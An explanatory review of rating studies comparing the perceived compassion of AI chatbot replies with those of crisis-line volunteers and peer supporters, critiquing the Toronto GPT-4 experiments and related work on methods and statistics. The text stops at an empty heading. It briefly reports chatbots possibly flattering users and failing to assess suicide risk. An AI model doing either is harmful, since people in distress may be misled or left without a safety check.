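# AI replies rated more compassionate than those of crisis-line and peer-support responders

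## Who answers people in distress, and how their empathy is measured

People in distress have long turned to strangers for support, by calling crisis lines or posting on forums for people with similar experiences. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many also write to chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from human writing to produce text). Psychologists compare these sources by collecting written replies from each and having third-party raters score them. These raters are neither the writer of the reply nor the help-seeker, the person in distress who receives it. In several such studies, raters scored a chatbot's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders or peer supporters. How far these results apply to support in a real crisis depends a good deal on who wrote the human replies and what the raters judged.

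### Crisis responders and peer supporters

A crisis responder is a volunteer or paid worker whom a helpline has trained to answer people in psychological crisis. The national service in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which has used that number since July 2022. More than 200 local centres answer its calls, texts and online chats, according to *988 Frequently Asked Questions* by SAMHSA, the federal mental health and substance use agency that oversees the line. Many of the centres listed in 988 Lifeline's *Careers, Internships, and Volunteer Opportunities* recruit both volunteers and paid employees, and both roles include training. By contrast, the Department of Veterans Affairs employs the responders on its own Veterans Crisis Line, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

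Training for 988 counsellors varies because each centre develops its own, though all centres must meet common standards for assessing suicide risk and for acting when someone's life is in immediate danger. The company that administers the line added self-paced online courses to supplement the local training, but KFF Health News' *988-Hotline Counselors Air Concerns* (2024) reported that counsellors wanted more preparation for the mix of calls they get. People contact 988 about loneliness, drinking, bullying and relationship trouble as well as suicide. A "trained crisis responder" can be a volunteer in their first month of shifts or a paid worker with ten years' experience.

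People who text 988 first answer a few automated questions, and people who open a chat fill in a brief survey. According to SAMHSA, a counsellor then joins and typically asks about the person's safety, listens, tries to understand how the problem affects them and offers resources. This takes many turns, and on the phone the counsellor can also use tone of voice and silence. Rating studies, including the University of Toronto experiments with crisis-line volunteers, use single written replies, which leave out most of this.

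Peer supporters are people without professional training, often with similar experience, who answer others on a support platform or forum. On TalkLife, a phone app, users post about how they feel and other users write back. Reddit, a general discussion site, hosts volunteer-moderated forums on depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Koko, a non-profit known for a disputed trial of AI-written messages, passes short notes of support between strangers through messaging apps. Peer supporters reply when they have time, sometimes hours after the post, and sometimes write only a line or two. Nobody has taught them a protocol, and they have no duty to ask about suicide.

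The word "peer" can mislead because it can mean either a forum user replying on their own or someone who works for a crisis service. SAMHSA lists "peer support workers" among the staff of mobile crisis teams, which visit people in person, and these workers serve alongside clinicians.

### How many people turn to chatbots

In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The share was 20% among those aged 18 to 29 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

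Surveys of young people found similar or higher figures. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and nearly two thirds of those users had told nobody. A year earlier, the same team had put such use at 13.1%, using slightly different wording. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that among 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had in the past month. Their most common reason was that chatbots are always available, followed by feeling less judged than when talking to people, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health*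 (2026).

Estimates for adults in general vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collected samples with estimates from 24% to 47%, while Pew's estimate is 10%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the questions are worded. People will answer differently when asked about "emotional support", "mental health advice" or "mental health support", and a question about feeling stressed includes anyone who has had a bad day at school.

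None of these surveys counts people in crisis. The nearest figure comes from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate may change substantially as its methods improve.

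Demand for human responders has grown too. SAMHSA counted more than 8 million contacts to the 988 line in 2025. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier.

### Empathy, compassion and responsiveness

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things, which the psychologist Mark Davis and his coauthors have tried to distinguish, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Perspective taking means forming an idea of what another person thinks or feels. Vicarious affect means coming to feel something similar oneself. Compassion, which Davis and his coauthors group with sympathy, is concern for another person's welfare together with a wish to relieve their suffering. A person can have one of these without the others, as when a con man understands what people think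 and feel but has no concern for their welfare.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, divided empathy into cognitive, emotional and motivational parts, which correspond roughly to Davis's three. Their raters read relationship advice and marked their agreement with one statement for each part, on a scale from 1 to 5. The cognitive statement was that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee", the motivational one was that the author seems motivated to engage empathetically, and the emotional one was that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". Because the emotional statement covers shared situations as well as shared feelings, someone who writes "I went through a breakup last year too" will score well on it whether or not the advisee's pain moved them.

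A compassion rating is usually the average of a rater's scores on a few agree-disagree items. A rater who scores a reply 5, 4 and 4 on three items gives it a compassion rating of 4.33.

Perceived responsiveness is the degree to which a reply conveys understanding, validation (treating the person's feelings as reasonable) and care. The concept comes from research on close relationships, where psychologists ask people how well a partner responds to them. It only partly overlaps with compassion. For example, "Sending you so much love" may seem compassionate, but it doesn't suggest that the writer has read the message.

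All of these scores measure what a reply expresses. Raters see only the text and can't know what the writer felt, a limit reflected in the word "seems" in Festor and colleagues' items. Language models have no emotions at all, according to the Association for Psychological Science, but people's replies can also differ from what they feel. A responder at the end of a night shift can write a warm reply while feeling very little, and a forum user in tears over a stranger's post may type only "same here, hang on". A rater would probably score the responder's reply higher.

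### Four measures of one reply

Suppose that a woman writes: "I got turned down for another job today. I've barely slept in weeks and I keep thinking everyone would be better off without me." She receives this reply: "I'm so sorry. To try that hard and be turned down again must hurt terribly, and no sleep makes everything heavier. What you're feeling makes complete sense. You matter more than you know." (Both texts are invented, and so are the scores below.)

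Researchers can measure the quality of that reply in at least four ways. The cheapest is to ask third-party raters, who might give it 4.6 out of 5 for compassion because it mentions the job and the lost sleep, names the hurt and says something kind. Researchers can collect many such ratings quickly. The raters whom Festor and colleagues recruited online each read five texts, finished in a median of nine minutes and earned £1. They had no relationship with the writer and nothing to lose if the advice was bad.

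An expert would instead judge whether the reply is appropriate to the situation. The remark that everyone would be better off without her is a recognised warning sign of suicidal thinking. A 988 counsellor would ask about her safety, which this reply never does. Its third sentence, "What you're feeling makes complete sense", is also a problem because her message ended on her being a burden, and she could take it as agreement. A clinician might well give the reply 2 out of 5. Expert ratings are imperfect too. When clinicians judged chatbot replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, while random judgments would agree about half the time.

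The third measure is the woman's own rating. Only she knows whether the reply addressed what was troubling her. She may feel understood for the first time in weeks, or she may give it a 2 because she thinks a stranger who has read three lines cannot know how much she matters. Her rating has an authority that an outside reader's lacks, but it is still an opinion, and people like being agreed with. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey called the chatbot's advice at least somewhat helpful, but the researchers note that such answers may reflect flattery by the chatbot more than good advice.

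Last, researchers can look at what happens to her after the reply. They might take a few minutes to ask about her distress before and after she reads it, or find out a month later whether she told anyone, saw a doctor or attempted suicide. The later outcomes matter most and are the hardest to study. People drop out of contact, and suicide attempts are rare enough that a study would need very many participants to detect a difference between two kinds of reply.

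The rating a person in distress gives a reply may not match what she does next. She might give a warm reply a 5, then close the app and tell nobody. If a plainer reply asked her outright whether she was thinking of suicide, she might rate it only a 3 but find, after answering, that she could tell her sister too.

### Labels, choices and effect sizes

In a blind condition, researchers do not tell raters whether a human or an AI wrote a reply. In a labelled condition they do, though the label may be false. Festor and colleagues took 50 pieces of advice written by people and 50 written by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and split their raters into three groups. They told one group that humans had written the advice, told another that an AI had, and did not tell the third who had written it. All three groups rated texts from the same mixed pool.

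This crossed design separates the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who readers believe wrote it. Researchers can measure the effect of wording by comparing human and AI texts under the same label, and the effect of belief by comparing the same texts under different labels. If rated empathy drops when readers believe an AI wrote the reply, the drop is the label penalty.

In practice, neither the labelled nor the blind condition fully controls what raters believe about a reply's source. Festor and colleagues reminded their raters of the label three times and still had to remove 288 of 931 participants who could not correctly recall their instructions. Raters in a blind condition can guess the source because many people now recognise a chatbot's style, and those who suspect a chatbot are no longer fully blind.

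Some researchers use a forced-choice design, in which raters must pick one of two replies instead of scoring them. A result of 50% means no overall preference. The percentage shows how consistently raters prefer one reply, but not how strongly. If every rater would score one reply 4.2 and the other 4.1, the first is chosen 100% of the time. Picking the better of two replies also differs from deciding, before reading anything, whether to hear from a person or a machine. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) treat ratings and preferences as separate questions, since someone can rate a chatbot's text highly and still want a human to answer.

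To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers use the effect size d (Cohen's d), the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average for AI replies − average for human replies) / standard deviation

If AI replies average 4.0, human replies average 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The scores still overlap a lot at d = 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 64% of the time.

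The same half-point gap gives d = 1.0 if the standard deviation is 0.5. A large d can therefore mean that the replies differed a lot or that the raters mostly agreed. The number of replies matters as well as the number of raters. A thousand people scoring the same ten replies give a precise estimate for those ten, but a much less certain one for crisis responders or chatbots in general. For this reason, Festor and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for some texts being better, and some raters more generous, than others.

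## Experiments that set GPT-4 against crisis-line volunteers

The main experiments comparing a chatbot with trained crisis responders come from psychologists at the University of Toronto. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people rated the compassion of replies from GPT-4 and from humans. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance for all four. The human replies came from laypeople in the first two experiments and from volunteers on a telephone crisis line in the last two. GPT-4's replies received the higher average rating in every experiment.

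The researchers wanted to compare the chatbot with more skilled people than earlier studies had. Those studies had relied largely on people with no training in emotional support, and the researchers knew of none that had used trained "experts" in empathy or even people chosen for being good at it.

### Where the replies came from

The researchers began with ten vignettes, first-person accounts of five positive and five negative experiences. They then collected three sets of 50 replies, each with five replies per vignette.

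To generate the AI responses, the researchers gave the vignettes one at a time to gpt-4-0125-preview, an early-2024 version of GPT-4, and asked it for an appropriate empathetic response. The model produces different text each time, so they repeated this five times per vignette and kept every response.

The lay set came from ten people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid study participants. Each person wrote compassionate replies to all ten vignettes. Three graduate students and four research assistants then ranked the writers by how compassionate their replies were overall, considering quality, emotional salience, relatability and detail. The researchers kept the five writers who most often ranked in the top five and called them "select" humans.

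Ovsyannikova and colleagues recruited crisis responders through an email sent to everyone who answers calls for the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which runs several helplines. Five volunteers each wrote replies to the same ten vignettes, and the researchers used all 50 replies after checking their quality. The "expert" humans in the article are these five volunteers.

For each vignette, raters saw one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human, each drawn at random from a set of five. A rater in Study 3 therefore read ten of the volunteers' 50 replies. Study 4 used only six of the vignettes, so its raters together judged at most 30 of the volunteers' replies.

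### What the raters scored

The raters also came from Prolific and lived in Canada or the United States. They marked, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that each reply reflected the emotional state in the vignette, was compassionate, and was impersonal. The researchers reversed the last score, so that a 2 for "impersonal" counted as a 4, and averaged the three. After rating the replies, the raters chose which of the two better addressed the experience in the vignette.

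Only the second item measures compassion directly. The first is closer to understanding, and the third measures whether the reply sounds meant for one particular person. None of them covers whether the advice is sound or whether the writer should have checked that the person was safe. A volunteer who used one of their few sentences to ask "Is anyone with you tonight?" might score slightly higher for sounding personal, but would get no credit for checking on the person's safety.

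Live Science's *People find AI more compassionate than mental health experts, study finds* wrongly said that participants had supplied their own experiences and then assessed the answers, but nobody in these experiments asked for help and received it.

### The four results

Raters in Study 1 were blind to the source of the replies, and raters in Study 4 saw labels. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers randomly assigned raters to a blind or a labelled condition. The table gives average compassion ratings, and its last two columns show GPT-4's lead on the negative and positive vignettes.

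| Study | Raters | Human writers | GPT-4 | Humans | Lead, negative | Lead, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (blind) | 54 | Selected laypeople | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 2 (half labelled) | 197 | Selected laypeople | 4.06 | 3.60 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 (half labelled) | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 4 (all labelled) | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | 3.91 | 3.41 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

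GPT-4 led by about half a point or slightly more in each study, and its lead was always larger when the vignette described something bad. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people associate empathy mainly with pain, and that sharing in someone's good news comes more easily between friends than strangers.

In Study 3, GPT-4's lead over the crisis-line volunteers rises from 0.61 points on all vignettes to 0.71 on the negative ones alone, which is about the same as its lead over the selected laypeople on those vignettes. The volunteers' replies to good news therefore don't explain their lower ratings, even though those replies make up half their score and crisis lines don't train people to respond to good news.

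The size of some published differences depends on how they are calculated. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.73 for compassion in Study 1. Every rater scored both kinds of reply, and this d is the average gap of 0.58 points divided by how much the gap varied between raters. Dividing the same gap by the spread of the raters' average scores, about 0.56, gives a d of roughly 1. Live Science reported that people rated AI replies "16% more compassionate", but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. In Study 3, 4.08 is 18% higher than 3.47. Numbering the same five options from 0 to 4 would make the averages 3.08 and 2.47, a difference of 25%.

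The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in two places. They switched statistical tests because the data violated an assumption of the planned ones, and they corrected their description of the forced choice, which they had wrongly registered as a continuous measure. They also ran the planned tests on the compassion ratings and got the same pattern, so these changes give little reason for doubt.

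### How much of the lead the label removed

In Study 3, GPT-4 led the volunteers by 0.83 points among blind raters and by 0.38 among raters who saw the labels. The label therefore removed 0.45 points, or 54% of the advantage:

(0.83 − 0.38) / 0.83 = 0.54

Study 2 gives a similar answer with different human writers. There the lead fell from 0.65 to 0.27 points, a drop of 58%.

The forced choices showed the same pattern. In Study 3, blind raters chose GPT-4's reply over the volunteer's in 74% of pairs on average, while raters who saw the replies labelled chose it in 62%, so labelling halved the margin above 50%. In Study 2, the figures were 68% and 57%.

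Individual raters varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation among labelled raters in Study 3 was 25 percentage points. If their choices roughly follow a bell curve, about one in three of them picked the volunteers' replies more often than GPT-4's. Among blind raters, it would be about one in seven.

The design can't show whether the 0.45 points reflect a penalty for AI or a bonus for humans. Because the labels were always true, a rater who knew that one reply came from a machine also knew that the other came from a person, and may have rated the second one higher. Festor and colleagues avoided this problem by putting both labels on texts from both sources. As Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe them, the labels in the Toronto experiments identified the source only as AI or human. If raters had known that the human had trained for a crisis line, they might have trusted the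 reply more, or expected more of it.

In Studies 2, 3 and 4, GPT-4's replies were still rated more compassionate than the human replies when both were correctly labeled. The labels cut the preference for GPT-4 by about half but did not reverse it. The University of Toronto's news story, *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, obscures this by saying that the preference "shifted" once participants learned the source.

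### Understanding, validation and care

Study 4 investigated why GPT-4's replies seemed more compassionate. Its 58 raters also scored each reply for perceived responsiveness, using three items for each of its parts (understanding, validation and caring). The understanding items covered paraphrasing the experience, asking more about it and expressing understanding. The validation items covered agreeing with the person, validating their feelings and using exclamations or judgements. The caring items included expressing empathy and offering support or comfort.

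GPT-4 averaged 3.23 for understanding against the volunteers' 2.99, and 3.54 for validation against 3.24. The widest gap was in caring, where GPT-4 scored 3.24 and the volunteers 2.69. All of these averages are fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, so raters found GPT-4's replies somewhat more understanding and caring than the volunteers', but still only moderately so.

The responsiveness results reported by Ovsyannikova and colleagues contain what look like two copying errors, neither of which changes the direction of the result. They give overall scores of 3.24 for GPT-4 and 2.97 for the volunteers, and describe these as averages across the three parts of responsiveness. The volunteers' score matches their average, but GPT-4's three scores average 3.34. GPT-4's reported leads in responsiveness on negative and positive vignettes, 0.64 and 0.36, are also identical to its leads in compassion.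 These average 0.50, which fits the compassion gap but not a responsiveness gap of about 0.3.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of GPT-4's lead in compassion was associated with its lead in responsiveness. They estimated that responsiveness accounted for between 0.18 and 0.39 points of the 0.50-point lead, or somewhere between a third and four fifths of it. GPT-4 still had a significant lead in compassion after they took responsiveness into account, so they call the mediation partial.

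This analysis is limited evidence about causes, because the same person scored each reply on both scales within a few minutes, and someone who liked a reply would tend to rate it higher on both. The scales also overlap, since "was compassionate" and "expressed empathy" are nearly the same judgement. To test whether responsiveness makes a reply seem compassionate, researchers would need to add a paraphrase or validating sentence to a reply, or remove one, and see whether the compassion rating changes.

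### Five volunteers and the word "experts"

An earlier version of the article was titled *The Kindness Machine: AI Outperforms Expert Humans in Expressing Compassion*. The published title is more careful, since it refers to what third-party evaluators perceive. Accounts outside the journal made the volunteers sound more qualified. The University of Toronto called them "professional crisis responders", and Live Science called them "human mental health experts". The Association for Psychological Science now lists "trained crisis responders" with physicians and therapists among the people whose replies participants liked less than AI's.

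All of these results are based on 50 short texts by five people. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, the plan for a review of research on crisis services, says that responders range from university students to trained therapists. Five phone volunteers from one organisation in one city can't represent all of them. These five took part because they answered an email, and they may have been the keenest writers there or simply had time.

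Ovsyannikova and colleagues averaged each rater's scores before running their main tests. Those tests therefore allow for the chance that another group of raters would have scored differently, but not for the chance that another five volunteers would have written differently or that other vignettes would have drawn out different replies. Psychologists call this problem stimulus sampling. The researchers calculated in advance how many raters they needed, but made no such calculation for responders.

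With 247 raters, the volunteers' average of 3.47 in Study 3 is uncertain by roughly a tenth of a point or less for the 50 replies rated. How well it represents crisis responders in general depends on how much the five volunteers differed from one another, and the article doesn't give their separate averages. If they scored 3.9, 3.7, 3.5, 3.3 and 2.95 (invented figures that also average 3.47), then by a rough calculation the average for crisis responders in general would be uncertain by nearly half a point either way, from about 3.0 to 3.9.

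On those figures, GPT-4's rating of 4.08 would still be ahead. Its lead would be in doubt if the standard deviation among the volunteers were about 0.5 instead of the 0.37 in the example. The lead of 0.38 points among labelled raters would be within the margin of error even at 0.37. The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five volunteers as a random sample and ignores the small number of vignettes. The researchers put their data in a public repository, so readers could replace the invented figures with real ones.

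GPT-4 also beat the selected laypeople by similar margins, so none of this makes it likely that its lead was a fluke. But it is doubtful whether the "experts" should be called that, and whether we can learn anything from these experiments about trained responders in particular, rather than people in general.

### Volunteers against selected laypeople

The volunteers did no better than the laypeople. Raters gave the selected laypeople averages of 3.50 and 3.60 in the first two studies, and the volunteers 3.47 and 3.41 in the last two. In a supplementary analysis comparing the two groups directly, Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters scored the laypeople's replies as no less compassionate than the volunteers' and did not prefer either group's replies.

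The comparison between volunteers and laypeople was uneven, so it doesn't show that crisis training does nothing for compassion. The researchers selected the laypeople for compassion and dropped the lower half, but they used every volunteer who wrote in. The volunteers could therefore be more compassionate than most laypeople and still only tie with the selected group.

The tie still matters for the headline claim, whatever its cause. If trained volunteers write no more compassionately than good amateurs, then beating them at this task is no harder than beating the amateurs. The word "expert" in the title refers to the volunteers' work on the phone, and the results don't show that they were also experts at writing compassionate replies, which is what the raters scored.

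The researchers attribute the result to the strain of crisis work, where time pressure, severe cases and competing demands can wear down a responder's compassion. They argue that ordinary people selected for empathy could therefore match or surpass crisis workers. Ovsyannikova, who has volunteered on a crisis line, told the University of Toronto that "AI doesn't get tired". Inzlicht and his coauthors had made a similar argument in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), contrasting ChatGPT with humans, who grow tired and reluctant to empathise over time.

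These experiments can't show whether fatigue, a real problem on crisis lines, explains the volunteers' lower ratings. Each volunteer wrote ten replies to vignettes, with no caller waiting and no severe case to recover from. The researchers did not measure how tired the volunteers were or compare their first reply with their tenth. The data fit another explanation just as well, which is that people who have learned to help by listening and asking questions over a long call have little chance to use that skill in a single written message.

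### What the vignettes left out

Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe the negative vignettes as depicting suffering and sadness, and do not mention suicidal thoughts or any other emergency. If the vignettes contained no emergency, the volunteers had no reason to do the part of their job that most distinguishes them from a kind stranger. Losing a pet or failing an exam calls for sympathy, which a good friend can provide as well as a crisis responder. The comparison would be different with a message from someone in danger. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, which did include a crisis scenario, therapists criticised the chatbots for failing to assess risk properly.

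The instructions may also have affected the ratings. The researchers told the laypeople to write a compassionate reply and asked GPT-4 for an empathetic one. They report that the volunteers provided "written empathic responses", but the article does not give the wording of the volunteers' instructions. If a volunteer wrote what they would say to a caller, they were doing a different task from a writer trying to sound compassionate.

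Length could also explain the difference in ratings, since readers may take a longer reply as a sign of effort. Ovsyannikova and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a chatbot's replies were significantly longer than doctors' answers on Reddit, but they do not report word counts for the replies in their own experiments or describe any analysis that adjusts for length.

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to people who receive the empathy themselves, and that longer relationships with a chatbot might turn out differently from one brief exchange. They also note that they did not measure how familiar the raters were with AI. They do not list the small number of responders as a limitation. In defence of the result, they argue that empathy is an interaction between two parties as well as a feeling in one of them, so a person could benefit from an empathic message even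 if the sender feels nothing. That seems plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because nobody received a message.

The researchers recommend using AI to supplement human care, particularly in "brief, written contexts". Inzlicht told the University of Toronto that chatbots may deliver a surface-level compassion that people find immediately useful, but can't provide the deeper care that gets to the root of a mental disorder. He also worried that lonely people could come to rely on the constant empathy of a chatbot and withdraw from other people.

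### Newer models and more human writers

Few, if any, studies have repeated the experiment with a larger group of crisis responders. Other researchers have used newer models and many more human writers, and their results help show which of the Toronto findings are likely to hold up.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Freelance writers with a background in psychology wrote 290 of the replies, and three language models wrote 303. Raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. The effect size was between 0.37 and 0.45, depending on the model. The paper also cites two reviews of similar research. One found an AI advantage in all 19 effect sizes, and the other found one in 13 of 15 studies. The direction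 of the Toronto result is therefore probably correct.

The human replies averaged 234 words. GPT-4 Turbo's were just as long, while those from Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, averaged only 147 words. Both models still scored higher than the humans. Longer replies may have helped GPT-4 in Toronto, but a model evidently doesn't need to write more than humans to score higher.

The best evidence on trained writers comes from *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment online. The researchers recruited 216 mental health professionals, including counsellors, psychologists and psychiatrists, with nearly 15 years' experience on average. Each wrote three replies, 648 in all. Laypeople wrote another 604 replies, one each, and four AI models from 2024 produced the rest.

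GPT-4o, a later model from OpenAI, first scored all of the replies from 1 to 7 for taking the other person's perspective. The AI models averaged 5.86, the professionals 2.64 and the laypeople 2.33. These scores deserve some suspicion because GPT-4o's own replies were among those it rated. The gap was much smaller when Bergner and colleagues asked 431 people to rate the replies after imagining that they had received a harassing comment and then a supportive reply. These people gave GPT-4o's replies 4.95 for perspective taking, the professionals' 4.23 and the laypeople's 4.11. For how far each reply made them feel heard, they gave GPT-4o's replies 5.43, the professionals' 4.15 and the laypeople's 4.39. Adjusting for length did not change these results.

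Bergner and colleagues avoided the uneven selection in the Toronto comparison by choosing replies that were typical of each group, rather than picking out the most compassionate lay writers. The professionals still did no better than the laypeople at making people feel heard, and they did slightly worse on emotional validation. This makes it more believable that mental health training adds little to how caring a single short message seems to readers.

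The study does not settle whether AI replies are more compassionate than those of crisis responders. The professionals wrote as if to a patient and the laypeople as if to a friend, which alone could make the professionals sound cooler. The human raters saw only 18 of the 648 professional replies, which lost most of the advantage of having so many writers. The messages that prompted the replies were insults and threats from strangers, such as "You're an idiot", which a person can often deal with by blocking the sender.

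## Rating studies that compare AI with peer supporters

Peer supporters, who have no training, should be easier for a chatbot to outscore than crisis responders. Raters usually prefer the AI's reply when the problem is an everyday one. There is less evidence on replies about suicidal thoughts, and some of it favors the peers. The studies also differ in where the peer replies came from. Some used messages that forum users had already sent, one had users write new ones, and one used a research assistant in place of a peer.

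### AI as a writing aid on TalkLife

The TalkLife trial tested AI as an assistant to peer supporters. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes HAILEY, a program the researchers built to suggest edits while a supporter is writing. In 2021, before ChatGPT came out, they recruited 300 TalkLife users, gave them all a short lesson in expressing empathy, and asked each to answer ten old posts from the platform. A randomly chosen 139 could ask HAILEY for help, and the other 161 wrote alone. The researchers filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, and they did not send any replies to the original posters.

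In the researchers' example, someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day, and a supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter taps a prompt offering help, HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" The supporter can accept the edits, reword them, ask for new ones or ignore them. The suggestions came from a language model based on GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-4. The researchers trained the model by rewarding edits that raised a reply's empathy score and kept the text fluent and relevant.

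Fifty other TalkLife users then compared 1,390 pairs of replies. They rated the assisted reply more empathic in 46.87% of pairs, the unassisted one in 37.40%, and the two as equal in the rest. Excluding ties, they preferred the assisted reply 56% of the time, a much smaller margin than GPT-4 had over the crisis-line volunteers in Toronto. HAILEY helped most among supporters who said they found writing replies hard. Raters preferred the assisted reply by 49% to 36% in that group, but only by 45% to 42% among the others.

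A person had the final say over every assisted reply, so these results don't show that AI can replace peers. Sharma and colleagues also tested replies that the model had written alone. TalkLife users preferred those 48.20% of the time, about as often as the assisted ones, so even this early model could seem as empathic as a peer with AI help. But users believed that a human had written only 36% of the model's replies, compared with 65% of the assisted replies and 70% of those peers wrote unassisted.

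The researchers also scored the replies with a classifier that rates expressed empathy from 0 to 6. Assisted replies averaged 1.77 and unassisted ones 1.48. The classifier is a proxy for what help-seekers value, and earlier research found that higher-scoring replies got more "likes" from the people who had posted. But a proxy can stop tracking the real goal once people aim for a high score. The researchers showed another 30 supporters the classifier's scores for their drafts without suggesting any wording. These supporters' replies scored 2.24, yet TalkLife users preferred them less often than the replies written with HAILEY's suggestions (38% against 48%). Thirty writers are too few to settle whether people wrote for the score, but this result is what one would expect if they had.

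How well peers write also depends on the circumstances. The unassisted group's replies scored about a third higher on the classifier than those the same posts had originally received on TalkLife. The group had just had a lesson in empathy, and people who volunteer for such a study may care more than most about supporting others. The empathy in their replies then fell by 26% between the first five and the last five, compared with 5% in the group with HAILEY. This gives some support to the Toronto researchers' view that people tire of empathising, but boredom could have the same effect in a task that paid most participants $5 or nothing.

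### Everyday problems

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) had three AI models write whole replies to 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. The models were instructed to answer as "a peer supporter". The 193 raters (192 according to the abstract) scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Human replies averaged 3.41. Mistral, a small model, averaged 3.70, while GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 both averaged 4.09.

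One research assistant with training in psychology wrote all of the human replies. The researchers asked the assistant to write whatever would best help the person feel better, because real Reddit users may be trying to inform rather than comfort. Replies had to be 100 to 150 words and could include personal stories. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but the stimulus sampling problem is even worse than with Toronto's five volunteers. If this assistant happened to write plainly, the human average would be low for that reason alone.

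In one post, a young woman wanted to comfort an older colleague after a breakup. The assistant told her to listen and be present, then suggested going out for food and a film without bringing up the breakup. GPT-4 praised her for caring, then suggested a small gesture. Either answer would be adequate advice.

Lee and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write replies with very little empathic understanding, and those averaged 2.21. In the reply about the colleague, it wrote that she would get over it. GPT-4's usual high score therefore depends on its instructions. Asking for very high empathy did not significantly change the average (4.14), so raters may already find its ordinary replies about as empathic as GPT-4 can make them.

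A second experiment, with 202 raters and 120 posts, included no human replies, so it doesn't compare AI with peers. The models' scores did hold up across more topics, with each average within 0.1 of the earlier one. The results also suggest that length may have helped some models. The researchers had set a limit of 150 words, but GPT-4's replies averaged 186 and Llama 2's 219. Mistral's averaged 137, and it had the smallest lead over the assistant.

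### Clinicians on real Reddit replies

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) used replies that peers had posted on Reddit's mental health forums. Two licensed clinical psychologists each read 50 posts, each with either a peer's reply or a short one from GPT-4. The clinicians knew that some replies might come from an AI, but not which ones. They scored three aspects of empathy as absent, weak or strong (0 to 2), then scored how far the reply encouraged the person to make a positive change, from 1 to 5.

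| | Peers, clinician 1 | GPT-4, clinician 1 | Peers, clinician 2 | GPT-4, clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth or concern | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Understanding of the person's experience | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Exploring their feelings | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Encouraging change | 2.08 | 3.08 | 2.31 | 3.13 |

GPT-4 was rated much warmer than the peers, but the peers did about as well at conveying that they understood. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 has no experiences of its own to relate to the poster's. One of the clinicians found its replies too direct, and the researchers noticed that it often acted as an adviser and recommended professional help.

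The paper describes GPT-4 as 48% better than peers at encouraging change. The first clinician's scores give that figure, but the second clinician's give 35%. The evidence is also limited, because GPT-4 wrote 56% of the replies, leaving only 22 from peers, and the two sources answered different posts. The two clinicians' empathy scores agreed only fairly to moderately well. Nobody had asked these peers to be empathic, and the TalkLife trial suggests that peers do better when asked.

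### Differences by the poster's apparent race

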